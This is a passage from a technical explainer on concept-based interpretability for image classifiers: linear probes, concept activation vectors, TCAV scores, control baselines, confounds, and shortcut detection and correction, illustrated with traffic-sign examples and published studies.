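Here $z$ holds the activations, $c$ indexes the channels, and each position gets an equal share of the constant $b$. For example, the weighted activations on a 2×2 grid might be 3, 1, −0.5 and 0.5, with $b=-2$. Adding −0.5 to each gives contributions of 2.5, 0.5, −1 and 0. These sum to the probe's output of 2, with most of the evidence coming from one corner.

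For "building", the maps often highlighted an upper corner of the photograph. The researchers suspect that the probe responded to sky as a sign that the photograph was taken outdoors. They report that the other visualization methods did not easily reveal this. Giving each channel the same weight at all positions made the corner highlighting much less common.

The map is exact for the layer's grid but not for pixels. Each position in the IDSIA network's last convolutional layer covers so much of the image that a map could not separate the edge of a sign from the road behind it. *ConceptSMILE* (Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by altering regions of the image itself, in this case a retinal photograph, measuring how concept outputs such as "blood vessel" change, and fitting a second model to the changes. For one source of concepts, this model explained 85% of the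 variation. Because reproducing the outputs well doesn't show that they follow the blood vessels, the researchers assess attribution accuracy separately.

If a probe has separate weights for each position, an engineer can also inspect the weights without any images. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) compute the length of the weight vector at each position. When their example images contained the concept only on the left, the weights were large on the left and almost zero elsewhere. On the copy of GTSRB with a telltale patch at the left edge, large weights there would suggest that a probe for "triangular" depends on the patch.

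### What a network provides without having learned the concept

Controls show how much accuracy a probe would reach for reasons unrelated to the concept. The simplest control shuffles the labels among the images and retrains the probe, which should then do no better than guessing on new images. *Refit the Probe* (2026) applied this control to networks that process sequences of symbols, with ten shuffles and three versions of each network. On a task where guessing gives 0.5, the average control scores stayed between 0.498 and 0.502, while the real probes scored almost 1. If a control like this scores well above guessing, the test is probably faulty, for instance because frames of the same physical sign appear in both the training and test sets.

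Hewitt and Liang proposed a more demanding control in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). They studied probes for grammatical categories and gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which it kept in all sentences. A probe can memorise these labels and apply them to new sentences, even though they mean nothing. Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

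$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the concept}-\text{accuracy on the control}$$

The equivalent control for traffic signs picks whole classes at random. Sixteen of the 43 GTSRB classes are triangular, so the control trains a probe to recognise 16 randomly chosen classes. The probe may well succeed, because a flat boundary can divide 43 points in any way if the space has at least 42 dimensions and the points are in general position, with no unusual alignment among them. The IDSIA network's first fully connected layer has 300 dimensions. If training has gathered the images of each class closely around one point, a linear probe there can recognise almost any group of classes. High accuracy for "triangular" would then show little more than that the network can tell the classes apart.

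Leaving whole classes out of the probe's training shows whether the probe has learned the concept or only an arbitrary group of classes. A probe for "triangular" should recognise a warning sign from a class it was not trained on, while a probe for an arbitrary group would have no basis for classifying that sign.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controlled baselines but criticises selectivity, arguing that the best solution to Hewitt and Liang's control task is pure memorisation, which makes the task unlike real language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control dropped substantially when the researchers replaced the trained language model with a random one, so accuracy on the control depends on the network's representation as well as the probe. A layer that separates traffic signs well would therefore lower selectivity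 by making arbitrary groups easier to recognise, even if it also represented triangles well.

A high selectivity does not rule out a confound either. A "horse" probe that relies on pastures would have high selectivity, because randomizing the labels breaks their link to pastures as well as to horses. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) nevertheless interprets high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property.

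*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to sort a language model's internal states into successful and failed ones. The probes could score well just by inferring each state's position, so a control shuffles the real labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position as informative as before. The real probes' AUC (the probability of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one) exceeded the control's by 0.284 on average for one model and 0.263 for another. For traffic signs, one could shuffle the labels only among equally blurred images, and the margin over this control would measure what the probe decodes beyond blur.

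Another control is to apply the same probe to an untrained network with random weights. Hermann and Lampinen did this with AlexNet and ResNet-50 in *What shapes feature representations?* (2020). Probes decoded colour perfectly from the last convolutional layer of the untrained AlexNet. On another dataset, probes identified shapes and textures with more than 60% accuracy, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Random filters preserve much of the information in the pixels, and a probe can learn to decode it. The high probe scores for shapes and colours in Dankworth and colleagues' networks may therefore partly reflect information that the architecture preserves without training.

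A trained network can also have units that match far more concepts than those of an untrained one. *Look, Listen and Learn* (2017) counted a unit as matching an action if at least four of the five images that activated it most strongly showed that action. The trained vision network had such units for 10 of 34 actions, and an untrained one for 1. When only three of the five images had to show the action, the trained network had matching units for 23 actions and the untrained one for 4.

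Random directions provide a baseline for whole sets of concepts. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) examined classifiers that turn a network's activations into concept scores and then predict the class from those scores. Replacing the learned concept vectors with the same number of random ones barely lowered the accuracy. Enough random directions preserve nearly all the information in the activations, so the class predictions can be accurate even if none of the scores measures the concept it is named after.

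A probe's margin over a control should be both unlikely to arise by luck and large enough to matter in practice. If the real probe beats all of 99 random groupings, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. But with thousands of test images, a margin of half a percentage point could be enough to beat them all, so the engineer should also set a minimum margin. When accuracy is near 100%, error rates are more informative than differences in accuracy. A probe with 99% accuracy on the trained network and 97% on an untrained one makes a third as many errors on the trained network. If the probe scores 100% on both, the comparison cannot show that training contributed anything, although the trained network may still use the concept.

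### How the choice of images changes the vector

Counterexamples are often random images, and another random sample gives a slightly different vector. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, analysed how quickly this effect fades. They kept the concept images fixed and let the number $N$ of random images grow. Under mild assumptions, the vector $\beta_N$ approaches a limit $\beta_\infty$, and the deviations follow a normal distribution:

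$$\sqrt N\,(\beta_N-\beta_\infty)\to\mathcal N(0,\Sigma)$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ describes the size and direction of the random deviations and does not depend on $N$, so the variance of the vector falls as $1/N$. Using ten times as many random images reduces the variance to a tenth and the typical deviation to about a third. Wenkmann and Garreau confirmed this on several image classifiers and on models for text and tables, training 50 vectors at each value of $N$ between 10 and 300 that they tested.

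By contrast, the variance of the TCAV score often fell at first and then stopped shrinking. The score is the share of a class's images for which a small step along the vector would raise the class output, so it counts only whether the effect on each image is positive, and for some images the effect is close to zero. For example, the effect might be clearly positive for 60 of 100 images, clearly negative for 20, and borderline for the other 20. If the borderline images all change sign together from one run to the next, the score jumps between 0.6 and 0.8, even when the vector hardly moves. The sign of a small but nonzero effect will eventually settle as random images are added, but this may take far more of them than anyone uses.

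Averaging over $s$ independent runs divides the variance of the score by $s$. In the example, each run has a standard deviation of 0.1, so the average of 25 runs has a standard deviation of 0.02. Wenkmann and Garreau therefore recommend several runs with a moderate number of random images for stable TCAV scores. For a stable vector, they recommend the difference of means with as many random images as possible.

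A stable vector may still fail to represent the intended concept. Under the theorem, $\beta_N$ approaches some fixed vector, but if the concept images all share a confound, adding random images only makes the estimate of the confounded direction more precise. The difference of means was the most stable method for a given amount of computation, but it did worst on the random backgrounds in *Probing the Probes*.

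Changing the dataset affects a concept's vector much more than drawing another random sample does. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) trained vectors for 32 concepts on the same scene classifier, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. The vectors predicted the concepts well within their own dataset, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. But the cosine similarity between a concept's two vectors averaged only about 0.08, and was slightly negative for "rock".

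Two vectors can detect the same thing even if their cosine similarity is low. If two channels always have the same value, one probe can put all its weight on the first and another on the second. Their predictions are identical, but their cosine similarity is 0. An engineer should therefore also test each probe on the other dataset. If a probe for "red border" trained on German signs fails on Austrian ones, the difference between the vectors matters in practice. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend choosing concept images that resemble the classifier's own training data.

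Nicolson and colleagues found that changing only the counterexamples can change what a vector means. They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, and then trained probes for clinical features. The probes reached only 50–65% accuracy when the counterexamples were random images. Accuracy rose to 60–75% when the counterexamples were images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, but the vector for "regular vascular structures" became more similar to the one for "irregular vascular structures" than to that of any other concept. The researchers suspect the two vectors were similar because both probes used the same counterexamples.

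The difference of means can give opposite concepts similar vectors. Suppose the examples of two opposite concepts have average activations of $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$, and both concepts use counterexamples with an average of $(0,-3)$. Subtraction gives the vectors $(1,3)$ and $(-1,3)$, whose cosine similarity is 0.8. The larger component is the same in both vectors because it reflects how the examples of both concepts differ from the shared counterexamples. Nicolson and colleagues concluded that neither set of clinical vectors could support an interpretation, although the accuracy had improved.

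### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the class

Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower" assumes that the network can recognise those objects. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with normalised average precision, which allows comparisons between common and rare categories. The median was 7.6% for the Broden concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes that researchers explain with them. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while the five main concepts in its explanation scored between 9.6% and 39.9%. They argue that a concept must be easy to learn for such an explanation to be correct, although this is not sufficient.

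This seems too strict for classes that depend on several concepts. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time, so a class can be easier to recognise than any one of those concepts. The argument is stronger when an explanation depends on one concept. If a classifier recognises "30" signs almost perfectly and a probe for the 3 often fails on the same images, either the probe is poor or the classifier is also using something else.

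### Entangled concepts and inconsistent layers

If two concepts usually occur together, their vectors tend to point in similar directions. Nicolson and colleagues call this entanglement and studied it with Elements, a dataset of synthetic images with coloured, textured shapes. They trained one network on images in which colour and shape were independent, one on images in which only triangles could be red, and one on images in which all triangles, and nothing else, were red. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association in the first network and a small one in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

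Even the small association was enough to make a TCAV score misleading. The second network's score for "red" was high for the class "striped triangles", although colour did not matter for that class. The network recognised all 2,374 test images of striped triangles, so it did not need red. Nicolson and colleagues attribute the high score to the overlap between the vectors.

GTSRB resembles the second case, since every triangular sign has a red border but some round signs have one too. Nicolson and colleagues often found that vectors for mutually exclusive properties pointed in opposing directions, so a vector for "triangular" may also encode "not round". A vector can also encode an object's surroundings. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the concept vectors of a residual network group by typical background rather than by how the animals are related.

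A vector is also specific to one layer. Vectors in two layers are consistent only if adding the earlier vector shifts the later layer's activations by the same amount for every image. A nonlinear function such as $\max(0,a-1)$ prevents this. Raising $a$ from 0 to 1 leaves its output at 0, but raising it from 2 to 3 increases the output by 1. Nicolson and colleagues prove that exact consistency is possible only for functions of a very special form, which networks are unlikely to have.

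In experiments on ResNet-50, probes for "striped" were over 96% accurate in every layer tested, but the TCAV scores indicated a positive influence on "tiger" only in a late layer and no influence in earlier ones. Agreement between layers was scored from 0, when half the layers indicate a positive influence and half a negative one, to 1, when all agree. The average was 0.87 for ImageNet, but 14% of the combinations of concept and class scored 0.5 or less. With four layers, a score that low would mean that at least one layer disagreed.

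Accuracy is not a reliable guide to the best layer either. Delzer and Bender note that the best layer depends on the concept and the architecture. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found several late layers in which moving along the "dog" vector did not particularly favour dog breeds, which they think is more likely due to poor alignment than to poor separability. Testing several layers and reporting the results for all of them avoids relying on one that happens to give the desired answer.

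### A protocol for "triangular"

An engineer who wants to claim that "triangular" is decodable from a GTSRB classifier could combine these checks, paying special attention to one confound, the amount of visible background. When the program crops a photograph to the sign, a triangle fills about half of the image and a disc about 79%, so the amount of background separates triangular signs from all others except the priority-road sign, a square standing on one corner.

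1. **Define and divide.** Count a sign as triangular if its plate is a triangle, whichever way it points. Leave yield, three warning signs and several other classes out of the probe's training, and keep each physical sign in one subset.
2. **Train.** Use mostly round signs with red borders as counterexamples. Train 30 probes with different samples in each of several layers, and choose the layer and settings on validation images.
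3. **Run the controls.** Train probes for 99 random groups of 16 classes, drawn only from the classes with a red border, so that the border remains as informative as it is for the real concept. Also train the probe on several untrained copies of the network. Test everything on the classes left out in step 1.
4. **Look.** Generate pictures for the vector from different starting noise, and make attribution maps for correct and incorrect predictions. Add test images for any new confound that they suggest.
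5. **Break the confounds.** Test the probe on about 200 images of each kind in the table below, none of which it has used in training.

| Test images | Correct answer | What they separate from the shape |
|---|---|---|
| Triangular sign with a blue border | yes | red border |
| Round red-bordered sign with a roadwork symbol | no | warning symbol |
| Triangular sign reading "30" | yes | absence of a number |
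| Round sign that fills half of the image | no | amount of background |
| Triangle printed on a rectangular board | yes | background in the corners |
| Ordinary signs drawn in the same style | as in GTSRB | drawing style |

The engineer has to set the failure criteria before step 5. It is reasonable to reject the claim if the probe does not beat all 99 random groups on the left-out classes, or if it scores below 90% in any row of the table. The rows should not be averaged, because a probe that only measures background could pass several of them. With 200 images, a score of 90% has a standard error of about two points. If the probe fails on the ordinary signs in the last row, the drawings are unsuitable and the test has to be repeated with better ones. If the probe scores only slightly higher on the trained network than on the untrained ones, the concept may still be decodable, but the engineer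 cannot claim that training produced the representation.

After a failure in step 5, training a new probe on images without the confounds can help explain it. *Shape-based Figure-Ground Organization in Vision Transformers* (2026) made this comparison for probes that separate objects from their background. Probes trained on natural images did poorly when only symmetry or convexity marked the object, but new probes trained on such images did much better, so the layers contained information about these cues that the original probes had largely missed. If a new probe for "triangular" succeeds on further images without the confounds, the original vector was wrong, but the layer does contain information about the shape. If the new probe also fails, the engineer can only report that no linear probe has found "triangular" in that layer.

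## Whether the classifier uses the concept

A probe can decode a concept that has no effect on the classifier's output. Suppose that one channel, $a_1$, responds to a red border and another, $a_2$, to the construction symbol, and that the classifier computes its score for "roadwork" as

$$z=3a_2-1$$

A probe can decode the border perfectly from $a_1$, so the border's concept embedding is $(1,0)$. But $a_1$ is not in the formula, so the classifier does not use the border for this class.

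An obvious test is to move the activations slightly along the embedding and see whether the score rises. The slope in that direction is the dot product of the embedding and the gradient of $z$, which is $(0,3)$. For the embedding $(1,0)$, the slope is 0, which is correct.

Now suppose that most of the red-bordered signs in the probe's training images also show the construction symbol. The probe then gives some weight to $a_2$, which tilts the embedding to $(0.8,0.6)$. The slope becomes 3 × 0.6 = 1.8 for every image. The test indicates that a red border strongly raises the "roadwork" score, although changing $a_1$ alone never changes that score.

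Delzer and Bender describe avoiding the tilt by training the vector on images from a single class. Every roadwork sign shows the symbol, so $a_2$ cannot help a probe tell roadwork signs with a red border from those without one, and the embedding returns to $(1,0)$. GTSRB has no roadwork signs without a red border, so the engineer would have to draw some.

### The TCAV score

In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim and colleagues turned this slope into a score for a whole class. Let $h(x)$ be the layer's activations for image $x$, $z_k$ the logit for class $k$, and $v$ the concept embedding, scaled to length 1. The slope for one image is

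$$S(x)=\nabla_h z_k(h(x))\cdot v$$

and the TCAV score is the share of the class's images $X_k$ for which it is positive:

$$\text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X_k: S(x)>0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

With the tilted embedding, the score of "red border" for "roadwork" is 1, the highest possible value.

Even a random set of images produces a vector, so a high score may be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore train the vector many times, typically 500, with a new batch of random counterexamples each time. They then use a two-sided t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, which Wenkmann and Garreau note is the score expected from a random direction. An engineer can check that value by also training vectors on random images instead of concept images and comparing the two sets of scores. In one layer of an ImageNet classifier, the concept "dotted" scored high for "zebra", but the t-test correctly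 rejected this result.

A negligible effect can be statistically significant in this test. For example, if the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, an average of 0.52 over 500 runs lies more than four standard errors from 0.5. All the runs also use the same concept images, so if those images tilt the embedding, they do so in every run, and a vector near $(0.8,0.6)$ passes easily.

The TCAV score also depends on the choice of layer. In the IDSIA network, each logit is a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's 300 activations, so its slope along a given vector in that layer is the same for every image. A single vector's TCAV score in that layer can therefore only be 0 or 1.

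The best-known results confirmed what people expected, such as the importance of red for fire engines and stripes for zebras. Others revealed associations that developers would not want, such as "female" with "apron". Kim and colleagues also followed up on the earlier observation that generated pictures of dumbbells always included an arm. Using only 30 images per concept from a search engine, they found that "arms" mattered more for "dumbbell" than the other concepts they tried. This measured an association that people had previously identified only by looking at pictures. But photographs of arms may also show people exercising, so the vector for "arms" could partly represent the weights.

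A controlled experiment gives stronger support. The researchers wrote captions into photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and trained four networks, each with a different proportion of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions. A network that relied on the captions should do badly on this test, so its accuracy gives an approximate measure of how much it relied on them. The TCAV scores closely matched this measure. For cabs, the networks relied more on the image than on the caption by both measures, whatever the error rate. Fifty people who looked at heatmaps of the same networks correctly identified whether the image or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, when guessing gives 50%.

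However, the setting favoured TCAV. To train the caption vectors, the researchers randomly shuffled all the pixels outside the caption, which removed the objects that normally accompany it. In ordinary photographs of signs with red borders, the borders still appear alongside whatever normally accompanies them.

### What a slope leaves out

A slope describes only very small changes. Suppose the score for "30" contains the term $4\min(a,1)$, where $a$ is the activation of a detector for the 3. On a sharp "30" sign, $a$ might be 2, so a slight increase doesn't change the score and the slope is 0. If a sticker covers the 3, $a$ falls to 0 and the score drops by 4. The classifier depends heavily on the digit, but the TCAV score is 0 on the images that show it most clearly. The TCAV score also counts only positive slopes, so it can't distinguish a concept with no slope from one that lowers the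 class score.

The size of the slope does not enter the score either:

| Concept | Slopes on 100 images of the class | TCAV score | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 on all of them | 1.0 | 0.01 |
| B | 5 on 60 images, −0.1 on 40 | 0.6 | 2.96 |

Concept A looks more important, although B affects the output about 300 times as much. Kim and colleagues mention that a measure could take the slope's size into account. Such a measure needs a scale, because a slope of 0.01 could matter if images with and without the concept lie 1,000 units apart along the vector. Multiplying the slope by that distance gives a rough estimate of how much the concept changes the logit.

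As with generated pictures, looking at a single logit can be misleading, because "red border" could have a TCAV score of 1 for all eight speed limits. To find out how the classifier distinguishes 30 from 80, the engineer should compute the slope of the difference between their logits.

### Removing, adding and editing

Larger changes avoid the problem of tiny steps. One option is to remove the concept's direction from the activations and let the remaining layers compute the output as usual. Delzer and Bender give the formula that a correction method called P-ClArC uses for this. With $v$ scaled to length 1 and $r$ the average activation of images without the concept, it is

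$$h'=h-(v\cdot h)\,v+(v\cdot r)\,v$$

This gives every image the same amount of the concept as a typical image without it. If accuracy hardly changes, the classifier apparently did not need that direction.

In the two-channel example, a sign with activations $(1,1)$ has a score of 2, and the reference $r$ is $(0,0)$. Removing the direction $(1,0)$ leaves $(0,1)$ and the score stays at 2, which correctly indicates that the border does not matter. Removing the tilted direction $(0.8,0.6)$ leaves $(-0.12,0.16)$, and the score falls to −0.52. Removal can therefore still mislead when the embedding is poor. Delzer and Bender state more generally that the confound and the features the classifier should use have to be roughly orthogonal in activation space, or the projection damages both.

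Removal can also miss a concept that the classifier uses. If two channels detect the 3 and the score depends on whichever is larger, removing one of them changes nothing. An engineer can train a new probe after the removal and, if it still finds the 3, remove that direction as well. The result also needs a baseline. Removing a random direction usually has almost no effect, because activations vary little between images along it. A fairer comparison removes directions along which the activations vary about as much as along $v$.

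The opposite test adds the concept, using the same formula with $r$ set to the average activation of images that have the concept. If the classifier uses the vector for the 3, adding it to the activations of "80" signs should raise the score for "30". A negative result is hard to interpret, because the classifier may use a concept only in combination with others. For example, adding a 3 to the activations of a blue arrow sign may not raise the score for "30" if the classifier also requires a red ring.

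Image editing can test this without a vector. The engineer replaces the 8 in a photograph of an "80" sign with a 3 and checks whether the prediction changes to "30". The road, light, dirt and blur remain the same, so a classifier that relied on them would still predict "80". The inserted digit should match the original's blur and brightness. As a control, the engineer can paste another 8 over the original. If that changes the prediction, the classifier is responding to traces of the editing.

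The effect of repainting a sign's border is harder to interpret than the effect of replacing a digit. A blue border differs from a red one in brightness as well as hue, and a greyscale classifier like Sermanet and LeCun's might respond to the brightness alone. Changing an "80" sign to a "30" sign produces another ordinary traffic sign, but repainting the border produces a sign that does not exist, so the score may drop only because the image is unlike anything in training.

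Editing an image can show that the output depends on a visible property, but not that it does so through the direction the probe found. Combining the two tests can show whether it does. Suppose the logit for "30" exceeds the logit for "80" by 6 on an original photograph, and falls 5 below it after an 8 replaces the 3. The engineer then runs the edited photograph again, but holds the component of the activations along $v$ at its original value. If the "30" logit now exceeds the "80" logit by 4, then 9 of the 11 points of change came through that direction and the other 2 came through something else.

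| Test | What it assumes | A typical wrong result |
|---|---|---|
| Slope (TCAV) | The effect of a tiny step represents the effect of the concept | No influence found for a clearly visible digit |
| Removing the direction | The direction contains all of the concept and nothing else | No effect because a second channel also detects the digit |
| Adding the direction | The concept has an effect without other features | No effect because the red ring is missing |
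| Editing the image | The edit changes only the concept | A response to the edges of the pasted digit |

A program called a counterfactual explainer can also make the edits. It changes an image as little as possible until the classifier's answer changes, and people then look at what is different. Delzer and Bender describe a classifier that had learned to recognise smiling from the opacity of a watermark. To turn "not smiling" into "smiling", the explainer made the watermark more opaque and did not change the mouth. An explainer can therefore expose a property that engineers designing their own edits would not have thought of changing.

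### Changes outside the normal range

In the removal example, the tilted direction left an activation of −0.12. If the channel's last step replaces negative values with 0, no image can produce that value. Training never fitted the later layers to such inputs, so their response is weak evidence of how the classifier treats real signs. The same problem can arise when each channel stays within its usual range but the combination of values never occurs.

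Large steps make this worse. An engineer who multiplies the vector by 50 may get "30" from any image, but the same might be true of a random direction. The size of the step should come from real images. If "80" signs average 1 along the vector for the 3 and "30" signs average 4, a step of 3 reproduces the natural difference. The engineer can then check whether the altered points lie much further from their nearest real neighbours than real points usually lie from each other. If they do, the result needs support from edited images.

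Edited images can leave the normal range too. Delzer and Bender explain that the smallest change that flips a classifier's prediction is often an adversarial example, which reveals nothing about concepts. Newer counterfactual explainers therefore generate their edits with a diffusion model, which keeps them close to natural images. But if the diffusion model was trained on the same biased photographs, it may have learned the companion feature as part of a natural "30" sign. It may then change the companion when it changes the digit, so the edit no longer separates their effects.

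### Dividing the credit between correlated concepts

Tests of a single concept have trouble when concepts occur together. Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, analyse all the labelled concepts at once. Their method estimates how much of the variance in a layer each concept explains, given the other concepts and the outcome that the network predicts. It works as follows:

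1. Find the combination of concept labels and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly, using a standard method called partial least squares.
2. Subtract this pair from the data and look for the next one. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% of the total.
3. For each pair, predict the activations from the concepts one at a time, starting with the concept that has the largest weight. Each concept gets credit only for the variance that the earlier ones have not explained.
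4. Add up each concept's credit over all pairs and report the rest as unexplained.

The shares of the concepts, the outcome and the unexplained rest always sum to 1, so one can compare them across layers.

Suppose "triangular" alone explains 64% of some component of the activations, "red border" alone explains 50%, and both together explain 66%. Each seems important when measured separately. ICON assigns 64% to "triangular" and 2% to "red border" if "triangular" has the larger weight. As Rane and colleagues acknowledge, this split is a convention, because the data do not determine how to divide the part that both concepts explain. The convention reduces false alarms, but it can assign almost nothing to a shortcut that the network really uses if a stronger concept occurs with it. ICON cannot separate identical labels, such as "contains a 3" and the class "30" in GTSRB.

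The researchers first tested ICON on simulated images, for which they could compute the true shares. They trained 90 networks and used 100 concepts, 85 of which had no influence on the images. On a scale from 0 (perfect agreement) to 1 (no agreement), ICON's error was 0.34 and 0.22 in the two hidden layers they examined, compared with 0.52 and 0.39 for the best of seven other methods. At the output, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 against 0.15). As the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts was multiplied by 8 to 12, while the importance that ICON assigned to them barely changed.

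The second experiment used ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images. The researchers inserted an artificial microscope lens into between 0% and 90% of the melanoma images and trained a VGG-16 network on each version. Across these networks, the share ICON assigned to the lens at the output, relative to the other concepts and the diagnoses, rose from about 0 to 43%. The researchers also examined the network trained without the lens, using test sets in which the lens was increasingly correlated with melanoma. ICON assigned the lens less than 1% in the last two layers, while the linear probe assigned it up to 12%.

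Scores based on TCAV also stayed high for this network, although the comparison puts them at a disadvantage. The researchers rescaled the TCAV score so that both 0 and 1 count as maximal importance. A concept with no slope has a TCAV score of 0, so it is counted as maximally important.

The lens could be decoded from the early layers of both the clean network and one trained with the shortcut, because it was visible in the test images. It disappeared in the later layers of the clean network but remained up to the output in the other. So even if a concept explains a large share of a hidden layer's variance, the classifier may not use it. In the two-channel example, the border would explain much of the layer's variance but none of the variance in $3a_2-1$.

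Rane and colleagues also examined a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy (guessing gives 50%). ICON indicated that the output depended mainly on sex. When they retrained the network on a subsample in which sex and drinking were uncorrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%. The drop supports ICON's result, though the smaller training set may account for part of it.

The method only observes the network and assumes that the layers encode concepts linearly. Its developers recommend checking any concept it identifies with targeted tests, and they leave open the question of when its shares have a causal meaning.

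### Correcting a shortcut

If a direction represents a shortcut, suppressing it should improve the classifier on images where the shortcut misleads. Delzer and Bender compared several such corrections on small, heavily biased datasets. In most of them, 98% of the images in each class had the shortcut feature associated with that class, and a training set of 800 images contained only eight exceptions per class. In the synthetic dataset Squares, the classifier has to decide whether a small square is dark or bright, but the brightness of the background nearly always predicts the answer.

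The uncorrected ResNet-18 scored 97.5% on validation images with the same bias as the training images. On a test set with equal numbers of all four combinations of square and background, it scored 51.1% overall and 1.8% on the worst combination. This test shows that the network relied on the background without using any concept vector, but it requires labels for the confound and enough images that don't follow the biased pairing.

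The table gives the accuracy averaged over the four groups. "Removal" is the projection described above. "Slope penalty" retrains the network with an extra term that penalizes a large slope along the confound's vector. "Edited images" adds counterfactual images with corrected labels to the training set.

| Task | Shortcut | Uncorrected | Removal | Slope penalty | Edited images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
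| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 79.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling | Opacity of a watermark | 51.3% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond hair | Gender | 72.7% | 74.4% | 74.5% | 79.1% |
| Cancer in tissue images | Colour cast of the hospital | 55.3% | 72.1% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 72.5% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

Removing one direction helped in every case, which is some evidence that the vectors captured part of what the networks relied on. However, some of the improvement may have come from further training, because Delzer and Bender continued to train the later layers after the projection. The remaining errors suggest that a single direction rarely contained the whole shortcut, particularly for gender, which consists of many features such as hairstyle, beard and makeup. The method with edited images did best on four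 of the five tasks, but a second network trained on unbiased data labeled the edits in place of the usual human expert.

The results also varied with the form of the bias. In another version of the tissue dataset, where only one class had a strong bias, removal raised the accuracy from 75.4% to 81.5%, edited images left it unchanged, and the slope penalty lowered it slightly. The validation set had only two exceptions per group, so choosing the best settings depended partly on luck.

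### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In all of these tests, someone first chooses a concept to examine. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanation methods, including TCAV, help users detect a shortcut they do not already suspect. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background to a single class as the shortcut.

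To confirm that a network relied on the signal, they added it to images that the network had not assigned to that class. The spurious score is the share of these images that the network then assigned to the class. They counted networks scoring above 0.85 as defective and those scoring below 0.1 as normal. An engineer could use the same image-editing test for motion blur in GTSRB by blurring sharp "30" signs as much as signs on fast roads are usually blurred. Blur also makes digits harder to read, so errors alone would prove little. A shift in predictions towards higher speed limits in general, rather than towards numbers that look like 30, would suggest that the classifier uses blur as a cue for speed.

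When the researchers tested for the tag or the stripes, TCAV detected the networks' reliance on them, but it was poor at detecting reliance on the blur even when they tested for it. When they left the signal out of the list of concepts, the scores of the remaining concepts did not differ significantly between defective and normal networks. A test on a short list of concepts can only detect large differences, but a user would hardly notice small ones either. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than heatmaps, which often highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it.

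In a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, Adebayo and colleagues told some of them about possible shortcuts and left the others uninformed. Participants rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Normal, uninformed | Normal, informed | Defective, uninformed | Defective, informed |
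|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only informed participants with TCAV scores rejected the defective classifier. Uninformed participants who saw any explanation rated it one point lower than those who saw none, but their median rating of 3 meant they were undecided. TCAV is therefore useful for confirming a suspicion about a visible shortcut. An engineer who has tested 43 sign concepts and found nothing wrong has learned little about whether the classifier uses blur, because blur was not one of the concepts tested.

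Later work has qualified this conclusion without overturning it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation method when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective after all. Like Adebayo and colleagues, it compares explanations from networks with and without the shortcut, but an engineer with one classifier has no copy without the shortcut. ICON's unexplained share can at least be a sign that something is missing. In a network that estimates age from brain scans, age and 30 other concepts left about 22% of the variance in the output unexplained. But nonlinear encoding can produce the same result, and the engineer can't tell from the share what is missing.

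Delzer and Bender tried to find shortcuts with Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which groups images whose heatmaps look alike so that a person can inspect the groups. It worked almost perfectly on Squares. For the watermark, only 20% of the images it assigned to one of the rare groups belonged there, and for hair colour it produced no usable groups. Automatic clustering nearly always failed, so the researchers drew the groups by hand. They doubt that someone who did not know the shortcut could have reproduced their results.

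Some of these failures were informative. SpRAy separated out a few tissue images with a black bar, which appeared in only one class in that sample. It often grouped the portraits by background colour. Nobody had planned either correlation, and the networks may have used them, but Delzer and Bender had no labels to test this with.

People can also manipulate concept scores. Someone can try many combinations of concept images, counterexamples and layers, then report the one that looks best. Auditors can limit this by choosing the images and layers themselves. A developer can also alter a network so that its slopes change considerably while its predictions stay almost the same, which makes slope-based scores unreliable in an audit. To address this, auditors can edit photographs the developer has not seen and check the predictions directly.

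## Finding concepts that nobody listed

A probe can only test for a concept that someone has labeled. Nobody had listed the arm that appeared with the dumbbells, or the black bar that Delzer and Bender found in their tissue images. Some methods therefore search a layer's activations for recurring patterns first, and people then decide what each pattern means. Schwalbe calls these concepts "mined", as opposed to "predefined".

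### Clusters of image segments

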